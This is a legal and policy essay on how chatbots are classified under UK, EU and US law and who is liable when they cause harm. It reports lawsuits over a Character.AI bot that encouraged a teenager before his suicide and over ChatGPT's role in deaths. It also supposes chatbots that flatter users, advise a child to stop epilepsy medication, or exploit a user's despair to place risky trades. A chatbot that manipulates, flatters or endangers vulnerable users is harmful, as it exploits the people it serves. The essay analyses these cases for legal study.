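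The Chinese measures include limits for minors. Services may not generate content that could encourage children to behave unsafely, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026). Separate rules from March 2026 require expert ethical review of some high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

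Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of the measures with the first New York and California laws. Xin argues that American legislators leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene only against extremes such as suicide, while China's regulators treat users as vulnerable and try to build social values into the product. That was a fair reading of the 2025 laws, which consist largely of notices and crisis protocols, but it no longer fits American law on children, since New York now restricts flattery and California limits how long a child may chat. The contrast still holds for adults, except where a New York company decides not to check ages.

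## Online platform or search service: chatbots under online safety law

Britain has no companion chatbot law like those of New York and California. Its main law on online harm is the Online Safety Act 2023, enforced by the communications regulator, Ofcom. Parliament wrote the Act largely with social media and search engines in mind, and it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot works like one of the services the Act defines, whatever users talk to it about. Eight in ten children use chatbots, compared with about two thirds of adults, and Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both groups turn to them for companionship.

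### The three categories

The Act places duties on three kinds of service:

- A user-to-user service is an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user created, uploaded or shared.
- A search service is, or includes, a search engine, meaning something that lets people search more than one website or database.
- A provider of pornographic content publishes pornographic images, video or audio itself, as opposed to hosting what its users upload.

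Part 3 of the Act places the heavier duties on user-to-user and search services. They must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content through them and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal material, such as pornography or content that promotes eating disorders. Part 5 mainly requires pornography providers to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

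The first category is very wide. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Smith (2026) points out that it includes dating sites, online games, file-sharing services and Wikipedia. Smith also cites a government estimate that the law would apply to 25,000 British providers, 80 per cent of them with fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a small discussion forum therefore has legal duties that a chatbot company with millions of users may not have.

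According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, an explainer published on 18 December 2025, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornographic content.

Such a chatbot falls outside both categories because the model composes the reply itself. The reply is neither content from another user nor a search result, even if the model learned from millions of web pages during training. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes the unregulated services in much the same way, as those that draw on their underlying model instead of the live internet and have no function for sharing content.

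All three categories rely on functional tests, which depend mainly on how content reaches the user and little on how it affects them. A forum has to guard against a stranger's message encouraging a teenager to self-harm, but a chatbot provider does not have to guard against the same message from its model, even though it is at least as dangerous.

### Four designs tested against the categories

If a companion app only lets each user talk privately to the company's model, without searching the web, sharing conversations between users or making pornographic pictures, its maker has no duties under the Act, however many children use it. If the maker adds explicit pictures, it must check users' ages, but it still has no duty to assess the risk of illegal content. Explicit text does not require age checks, because Part 5 excludes text-only pornography. If a user posts a screenshot of a conversation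 on a forum, the forum, not the app, becomes responsible for dealing with it.

A site where users publish characters for each other is a user-to-user service, because one user can encounter a character that another user wrote. Ofcom said in an open letter of November 2024 that whatever such a character produces is also user-generated content. The law is less clear about characters that the company wrote. A private conversation with one of those looks much like a conversation in the closed app, so a teenager who talks to two characters on the same site might have the Act's protection with only one of them.

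A chatbot with web search is a search service if it draws on more than one website or database. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that, even then, Part 3 of the Act covers the chatbot's output only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. If a user asks for the day's news and the chatbot looks it up, the answer is search content. If the user then says he feels hopeless and the chatbot replies without searching, the reply generally is not search content, though few users would notice the difference. Ofcom took time to settle its view of such products. In November 2025 one of its officials, Mark Bunting, was still describing its approach as "case by case" (Figueiredo, 2025).

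A chatbot inside a social network is easiest to regulate when it posts publicly, because other users can see its posts and the network has the same duties for them as for a person's posts. If the network also offers private one-to-one conversations with the chatbot, the Act covers their content only if the chatbot searches, the user can share its output, or the output is pornographic.

### The investigation of X over Grok

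This last distinction soon mattered in the case of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on the social network X and also exists as a separate service. Around the new year, people used Grok's X account to create and share sexualized fake images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties that X may have broken. They include assessing the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, taking proportionate measures against intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, removing such material swiftly, and keeping children away from pornography. All are duties of a user-to-user service. X said it had taken measures, including limiting Grok's images by location.

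Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, but concluded in February that it could not pursue the company over illegal images that users made privately in the standalone Grok service. It could investigate X if Grok posted the same picture in a public thread, where other users could see it. Ofcom was still examining whether xAI had broken the age-check rules for pornography.

Criminal law and data protection law do not make this distinction. On 6 February 2026 it became a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, so a person who used the standalone service for this could be committing an offence that the service had no duty under the Act to prevent. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation of both X and xAI on 3 February. The regulator can examine how the companies developed and deployed Grok,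 because data protection law applies to anyone who processes personal data.

Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X on 14 October. It had found that accounts without a verified adult owner could, under certain conditions, still see pornography that X had meant to restrict. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children without making a finding on them. It is still investigating illegal content. Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case and let X reply, but says it aims to publish another update before the end of 2026.

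### The investigation of Novi over Joi.com

Ofcom's other case is an investigation, opened on 15 January 2026, into Novi Ltd, which runs Joi.com, a companion service where people talk to AI characters. According to *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the United Kingdom.

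Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) alleges that the company may have failed to use highly effective age checks to keep children from pornography, and may not have carried out and recorded an assessment of whether children can access the site. These duties are in sections 12 and 36 of the Act. Section 12 applies only to user-to-user services, so Ofcom apparently believes that Joi.com's users can encounter content from one another. If Novi were only a pornography provider, it would have a similar duty to check ages under different provisions. Novi could contest Ofcom's choice of provisions.

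The case has little to do with companionship. Ofcom has alleged nothing about whether the characters encourage dependence or how they respond to a user in crisis, which the American companion laws mainly address. Novi could answer both allegations by introducing proper age checks and keeping its records in order, without changing how its characters talk to adults. Ofcom's case page still listed the investigation as open in June 2026.

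### The power to bring chatbots within the Act

Ofcom has consistently said that any change to its powers is a matter for government and Parliament. In February 2026, after the Grok scandal, ministers announced that they would extend the rules on illegal content to chatbots through a crime bill already before Parliament. In the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers wrote that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The government published its proposed amendment on 2 March, and the bill became law on 29 April.

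The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act but did not itself add chatbots to that Act. Section 216A lets a minister amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. The section defines an "AI service" as an internet service "capable" of generating AI content, whatever proportion of its content is AI-generated. This definition would cover all four designs above, along with image generators and office software that drafts emails. Like California's definition of a companion chatbot, it depends on what the system can do. Ministers may narrow it by exempting particular kinds of service or setting thresholds.

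The government argued in its memorandum that it needed a flexible power because the technology was changing and it was still gathering evidence. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that critics objected to the power's breadth. Ministers cannot usually rewrite an Act of Parliament by regulation. The government replied that the power has limited purposes and that new duties would resemble existing ones. Both Houses must also approve any regulations, although they cannot normally amend them. The objection is fair, because a company cannot yet tell from section 216A whether it will be covered, or by which duties.

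It can be hard to decide when a chatbot's output is illegal, because many offences require intent. Under the Online Safety Act, a company judges content by whether it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element. If a bot produced the content, the company considers the state of mind of whoever it may assume controls the bot. In a private conversation, this could be the user who wrote the prompt or the company that runs the model, and perhaps neither intended the result. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) includes a demand that ministers remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content. Section 216A lets ministers change the provisions on bots but does not oblige them to.

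The power also leaves a large gap because it concerns illegal content and crime. A chatbot that flatters a child, discourages her from seeing friends or claims to love her is usually doing nothing illegal. New York's S9051B would restrict all three. Ministers may be able to address some of this conduct under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed in 2026, which gives them further powers over children's use of online services. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the government to use both statutes.

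The government also plans to ban under-16s from social media, but the ban may miss closed companion apps too. Smith quotes a minister as saying that it would cover "user-to-user platforms" that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have an algorithm. Users of a closed companion app post nothing to each other, so a 14-year-old could lose access to a social network but keep the companion.

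By 6 December 2026 ministers had made no regulations under section 216A, and the closed companion stays outside the Act until such regulations take effect. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December unless they publish draft regulations first. In October, Ofcom published its first statutory *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), which the Act requires at least every three years.

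### Platform and search engine in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has two similar categories, but some of its definitions are narrower. An online platform is a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, unless this is only a minor feature of another service. An online search engine lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. A chatbot that searched only three medical databases would therefore be a search service in Britain but not a search engine in the EU.

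A service's duties depend much more on its size in the EU. All platforms and search engines have some duties, but the strictest apply only to those that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as having at least 45 million average monthly users there. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to minors, elections, and users' physical and mental well-being. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

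On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms because their users create content and share it publicly.

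Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. In the EU, as in the UK, a chatbot's category depends on the service it is part of. Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, "as Grok is". The Commission already supervised X as a very large platform, and opened its own investigation over Grok on 26 January.

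The search engine label is easy to defend for part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued for it in 2023, when OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT access to the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), they note that users can now make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine, and that OpenAI has treated it as a search engine in its transparency reports since 2024. But they point out that most people don't use it for searching. Someone who asks ChatGPT to help with an essay or listen to a complaint may never trigger a search.

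It is unclear whether the designation covers those conversations. The Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine contrast this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because the law requires a designated company to examine risks from its service and "related systems". This reading is reasonable because the same model writes the answers whether or not it searches. OpenAI could reply that a private conversation without search is a separate service, much as Ofcom separates a chatbot's search results from the rest of its output.

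The Commission's approach has an advantage over Britain's new power, because the duties of a designated service extend to harms that are not illegal, such as damage to mental well-being. But it depends on ChatGPT having both a search function and a very large number of users. A closed companion app with 50 million European users would have enough users, but would probably be neither a search engine nor a platform. A site where users publicly share the characters they create could be a platform, and would face the strictest duties if it grew large enough.

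ChatGPT's additional duties apply from January 2027. If OpenAI leaves ordinary conversations out of its first risk assessment, the Commission will have to decide whether ChatGPT's classification as a search engine covers them.

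## Product, service or speech: how courts label a chatbot after harm

The regulatory categories mostly determine what a company must do before anyone is hurt. After an injury, the victim or the family can sue for damages, and an American court may have to classify the chatbot again, this time as a product, a service or speech. The label affects what the plaintiff must prove and whether a jury hears the case.

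### What each label changes

A maker is strictly liable for a defective product, which means the injured person must prove the defect and that it caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Most chatbot suits allege a defective design or a missing warning. In California, where many of these suits are pending, a plaintiff who shows that a design caused an injury can force the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states expect the plaintiff to describe a safer design, which brings the claim closer to ordinary negligence.

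A service provider is usually liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly before release could defeat a negligence claim even if the chatbot turned out to be dangerous.

If the chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment may defeat both kinds of claim. American courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed films, songs and games for deaths, including the suicides of minors.

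The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption" and excludes services. It lets judges extend the term to other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way to tangible property. A plaintiff injured by an app needs that extension to bring a product liability claim. Even then, product liability rarely covers purely financial loss, so it would probably not help an investor whose trading agent lost her savings.

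### Section 230 when the company's model wrote the words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has protected online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information".

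This protection easily fits a forum that hosts a stranger's message, but it fits a chatbot company poorly, because the company's own model generated the reply and the company is therefore at least partly responsible for creating it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section as members of Congress, have said that it should not cover generative AI. A company could argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, which is more plausible if the chatbot quotes a web page or plays a character that another user designed. No court had ruled on the question by October 2025, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

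Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by challenging a service's design rather than its content. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) traces this approach to the social media cases, in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl of California held that the section protects publishing decisions but not design decisions. The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a dangerous challenge the app had recommended to her. The court held that Section 230 did not apply to TikTok's recommendations because they were its own expression. If choosing other people's videos counts as a company's own expression, text from the company's own model should count too.

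Chatbot companies have trouble using the First Amendment and Section 230 as defences at the same time, because insisting that a chatbot's output is the company's own speech strengthens the First Amendment argument but weakens the claim to Section 230. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects AI developers to face more risk from claims about design and duty of care than from claims that Section 230 would block.

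### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media, according to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary for law students. His parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character whether she wanted him to come home to her. The chatbot said yes, and he died moments later.

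His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the output was protected speech or, failing that, that the app was a service. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court for central Florida, let most of the case proceed. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what caused the death.

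The judge accepted that courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned flaws in the app itself, but not where they concerned the "ideas or expressions" it contained. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that she pointed to flaws such as the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. Under this approach, Garcia could use product law to argue that the company let children use the app without checking their ages, but not to argue that the Daenerys chatbot gave a harmful answer.

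On speech, the company relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes, and Conway agreed that it could raise that right on their behalf. But *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (Brittain, 2025) reports that she found the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She did not hold that it wasn't, so the company could have raised the argument again once the evidence was in.

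The negligence claim also survived because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. Conway allowed a claim under Florida's consumer protection law too, based partly on characters that insisted they were real people and others labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, since the underlying model began at Google. Goldman warns that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for what other companies build on its model, and so discourage developers from licensing models at all. Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

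Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The free speech group FIRE supported such an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warning of the consequences if AI output had no constitutional protection. Conway refused permission to appeal. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", as quoted in *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026). Character.AI and Google agreed to settle other families' suits the same month.

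As a result, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from a conservative think tank, discusses the questions that remain open, including causation, which is at least as hard to decide as the label. In the suit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines and trusted people. His parents can reply that if ChatGPT recognized the danger that often, it should have ended the conversation. If the case settles, no jury will choose between these accounts.

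### The cases of 2026

The most useful ruling of 2026 for plaintiffs came in a social media case. On 9 June a California judge refused to overturn a verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a child, rejecting arguments based on Section 230 and the First Amendment. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* (2026) cautions that courts may treat language models differently and that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule. Section 230 should be less of an obstacle for plaintiffs in chatbot cases, because a company cannot blame its users for what its chatbot wrote, but the First Amendment may protect companies more, because a complaint about a chatbot is harder to separate from its words.

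The orders in the chatbot cases were mostly procedural. On 3 February a California judge grouped suits over OpenAI's GPT-4o model under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused challenges to the complaints. There were twelve suits at that point, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The title describes what the plaintiffs allege, and the order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

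On 13 April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let *Lyons v. OpenAI* continue alongside a related state case. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, and the federal case concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. Seeborg wrote that federal courts often decide product liability questions "especially about new technology". He was explaining why the case belonged in his court, so the remark does not determine whether ChatGPT is a product, a service or speech.

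A San Francisco judge acted faster that month in a suit by a woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account closed and hand over his chat logs. A court can evidently protect someone from a chatbot user without first deciding whether the chatbot is a product, a service or speech.

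OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

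State governments have mostly avoided the dispute over labels by suing over deception. Kentucky brought the first state case against an AI chatbot company in 2026, accusing Character.AI of breaking consumer protection and privacy law. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, including a rating of the app as suitable for children of 12 or 13. A state need only show that such a claim was misleading, as in Texas's investigation of chatbots posing as therapists. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same allegations, and they may well disagree.

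### Arguments for and against each label

Plaintiffs call a chatbot a product because a company designs it, tests it and releases the same system to millions of people who cannot inspect it. The traditional reasons for strict liability apply, since the maker knows most about the danger, can reduce it, and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers.

Goldman objects that Conway's line between design and expression fails because nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. This is partly right. A plaintiff can describe a missing age check as a defect without quoting a single message. But if the complaint is that the company trained its model to agree with users, that design choice does harm only through the words the model produces, and a court would have to read the conversation to decide whether the design was defective. Goldman also argued that the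 First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. That argument is weaker now that the Supreme Court has upheld age checks for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

The argument for the service label is that the company transfers no goods to the user. The user pays a subscription, or nothing, for replies that the company's computers produce one at a time, and the company can change the system overnight. However, courts spare services from strict liability largely because a service depends on someone's judgement in the individual case, and no employee exercises judgement over a chatbot's reply. In a negligence claim, a court would examine how the company designed and tested the system, which is much of what it would examine in a product claim. The service label would mainly shift the burden of proof in the company's favour.

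Defenders of the speech label point out that chatbot output consists of words. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway's ruling is mistaken, and Goldman thinks it is plainly wrong to deny that strings of words are speech. Readers have a right to receive information, whoever wrote it. A company that could be liable for any sentence would also presumably make its chatbot refuse to discuss medicine, grief or politics.

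*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* takes the opposing view, that words count as speech only if the speaker knew what they were saying when they said it. On this view, Daenerys's messages to Sewell Setzer would not be speech, because nobody at Character Technologies knew what the chatbot would write. This would leave a great deal of useful output unprotected, so courts may prefer a narrower answer, that speech can be protected in general and still lead to liability. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence. If a person can be liable for such words, calling a chatbot's output speech does not by itself rule out liability.

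### What legislatures have decided

The European Union has settled part of the question by legislation. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a product is any movable item, and the term "includes electricity, digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software". The recitals, which explain the drafters' intentions, list AI systems as an example of software. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot already on sale falls under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, and will probably stay under it until its maker releases a substantially changed version.

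A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- Damage includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", along with death, physical injury, and loss of property or personal data. Purely financial loss does not count.

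Conway's problem remains under the Directive. According to a recital, information is not a product, and liability should not extend to the content of media files or e-books. A chatbot company will argue that a harmful reply is information. The claimant will answer that the reply is the software's behaviour, like a wrong dose from a faulty insulin pump. The claimant has the better argument, because an e-book's text exists before anyone opens it, while a chatbot produces its text by running. The EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

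British product law is still limited to physical things. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which creates strict liability, defines a product as "any goods or electricity". The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets ministers write new product safety rules, defines one as "a tangible item that results from a method of production". Rules under the 2025 Act can cover software inside a physical item, but a chatbot that people reach through a website is outside both definitions. An injured user would have to prove negligence or, if they paid for the service, claim that the digital content was not of satisfactory quality. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began a review of the 1987 Act in 2025, partly because of software.

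In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would declare AI systems to be products and let injured people and state attorneys general sue their developers in federal court. A 2023 bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 protection against claims about generative AI. Neither has become law. Even if Congress adopted the product label, a company could still raise the First Amendment, because a statute cannot override the Constitution. State companion chatbot laws such as California's let injured users sue for breach of specific duties, whatever the chatbot's label.

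### One sentence in four forms

Suppose Leo, an 11-year-old with epilepsy, comes across this sentence: "If you have gone a year without a seizure, you can stop taking your tablets." He stops taking them and is injured in a seizure. His legal position depends heavily on where the sentence came from.

| Source | United States | EU, under the new Directive | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed book | Text is not a product, and is usually protected speech | Information, not a product | Text is probably not a product |
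| Human counsellor | Service: negligence | Service: national rules on fault | Service: negligence |
| Chatbot app | Disputed | Software is a product, but it is unsettled whether a sentence can be the defect | Not a product: negligence or contract |
| Chatbot in a toy | Toy is a product, but the company may call the sentence speech | Product, including its software | Product, though courts have not settled whether a sentence can be the defect |

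A publisher sued over harmful advice in a book would probably win. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. Both sides in a chatbot case can cite that passage. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

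A counsellor who gave Leo the same advice would be providing a service. Leo's family would have to show that a competent counsellor would not have given it, which should be easy, since advice on stopping a prescribed drug should come from a doctor. The First Amendment would not help the counsellor much, because the Supreme Court has accepted malpractice suits as an ordinary way to regulate professional conduct, even when the malpractice consists of words.

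If the sentence came from a chatbot, the family would try to attribute it to the chatbot's design. They might allege that the app had information about Leo's age and epilepsy, that the company had trained it to tell users what they hoped to hear, and that it had no safeguard against advice to stop medication. The company would reply that the complaint is about one sentence, which would be protected in a book. Here the chatbot resembles the counsellor more than the book, because it answered one child about his own illness. Plaintiffs have begun to make that comparison. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure drug.

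A talking bear that runs on the same model is a tangible product everywhere, so the family no longer has to argue about the app's form. A judge would probably find the product label more natural for a toy, because parents expect a toy to be safe for a child and don't expect the same of a library. Logically, though, the bear's physical form should change little, since a book is tangible too and the *Winter* court still separated its paper from its ideas. The family could also try to sue the model's developer as the supplier of a component, as Garcia did with Google. The difference is greatest in Britain, where Leo's family could bring a strict liability claim against the maker of the bear but not against the maker of an app that gave him identical advice.

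## Oversight gaps, and whether to stretch old categories or write new ones

A lawsuit can compensate Leo's family after his injury, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking the chatbot beforehand. That is the job of regulators, and disputes over categories leave some services without a regulator. An oversight gap is a harm or service that no regulator supervises in practice.

An oversight gap is rarely a complete absence of law. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Crootof and Ard (2021) add in *Structuring Techlaw* that even the inventor of an entirely new gadget must follow commercial law to sell it. Likewise, the maker of a companion app must keep its contracts and avoid deceiving its customers from the day the app launches.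 But there may be no authority with rules that address the particular danger.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap arises when no definition fits, as with a closed companion app under Britain's Online Safety Act. Crootof and Ard give an older example from US gun law. Federal law requires a licence to make guns for sale but not for personal use, because few people could build a working gun at home. 3D printers have made this much easier, and the licensing rule does not apply to someone who prints a gun and keeps it.

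In other cases a service fits a legal definition but the regulator declines to enforce it. The FDA's policy on Whoop's blood pressure feature is an example, because the agency never conceded that the feature is not a device.

A regulator may also enforce duties that aim at a different harm, a gap that is easy to miss because the service looks regulated. Ofcom's case against Joi.com, for example, concerns age checks and record-keeping. Disclosure rules for companion chatbots have a similar weakness, because they protect people who might mistake the chatbot for a human. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, doubts that disclosure alone achieves much. It quotes a Reddit user who knows his partner is an AI and does not "doubt the reality" of the relationship.

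Finally, two authorities may claim the same service under conflicting rules. American officials have variously treated cryptocurrency as a currency, a security and a commodity. Crootof and Ard call this an overlap, and note that overlaps are often harmless because a company can obey both sets of rules. An overlap becomes an oversight gap when the dispute stops enforcement. In New Jersey, a court order bars the state's gambling regulator from enforcing its rules against Kalshi, and the retail protections that the CFTC proposed in December are not yet in force.

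### Gaps and deliberate choices

A legislature may also examine a risk and decide to leave it alone. Crootof and Ard mention two reasons for doing so, to encourage innovation and to save limited lawmaking time for greater dangers. American wellness software is an example. According to *Genetic database software as medical devices*, the FDA was already choosing not to enforce device rules against such software before Congress wrote that policy into the Cures Act. California's legislature made a similar choice when it removed the rule on unpredictable rewards from SB 243.

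The best way to tell a deliberate choice from a gap is to ask whether someone with authority considered the particular harm and accepted it. Whoop's feature mostly passes, because the FDA had considered the danger of a falsely low reading before it changed its policy. Closed chatbots in Britain look more like a gap. Ministers moved to bring them under the Online Safety Act less than three years after Parliament passed it, which suggests Parliament had not meant to leave them out.

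A deliberate choice can also become a gap when the facts change. Congress excluded healthy-lifestyle software from the device definition in 2016, when a typical product counted steps or calories. A chatbot that discusses loneliness every night may fit the words of that exclusion, and a court may well agree, but its maker cannot claim that Congress weighed the risk of such conversations. Bennett Moses explains in a later article, *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), that a rule can be clear about a new activity and still leave it out inappropriately because its drafters did not have that activity in mind.

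### One service under every category

Suppose a company sells Wren, a companion app, for $15 a month. Wren remembers what its user says, talks with her about low mood and can place trades in a brokerage account she links. The company advertises Wren as a friend for every part of life, but states in its terms that Wren is not a therapist, a medical device or a financial adviser.

Ruth, a subscriber in California, tells Wren most nights that she feels worthless and worries about money. Wren suggests that taking charge of her savings might help and, with her general permission, puts $12,000 of her $30,000 into three small companies. A month later she has lost $5,000, sleeps badly and talks to Wren more than ever. The table shows how the categories would apply to her case, and how her position would differ in Illinois and Britain.

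| Category | What would trigger it | Main duty | Authority | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device (US) | A purpose of diagnosing or treating a disease, such as depression | Usually, FDA clearance or approval before sale | FDA | Talk about low mood that the maker does not offer as treatment |
| Licensed therapy (Illinois) | Offering therapy to the public | A licensed professional must conduct it | State licensing department | Comfort that the company does not offer as therapy |
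| Investment adviser (US) | Advising on securities, or managing them, as a paid business | Register and act in the client's best interest | SEC or a state | Wren's effect on Ruth's mood apart from her investments |
| Broker (US) | Carrying out securities trades for others | Seek the best reasonably available terms | SEC and FINRA | Bad trades that the broker did not recommend |
| Companion chatbot (California) | Being capable of meeting a user's social needs | Disclose that it is an AI where users might be misled, and keep a crisis protocol | Injured users, through the courts | The trades, and an adult's growing dependence |
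| User-to-user or search service (UK) | Users encountering each other's content, or a search of several websites | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Ofcom | Wren altogether, if it does neither |
| General consumer law (US) | Selling to the public | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | FTC and state attorneys general | Harm that is neither unfair nor deceptive in the legal sense |

The adviser category covers more of this than any other. Wren's maker is probably an adviser for the same reasons as the maker of Dana's trading agent, and the disclaimer in its terms is unlikely to change that. A registered adviser that used a client's despair to win her agreement to risky trades would probably breach its duty to her. But the SEC's examiners, who know about portfolios and conflicts of interest, are not well placed to judge how an app should talk to someone who feels worthless.

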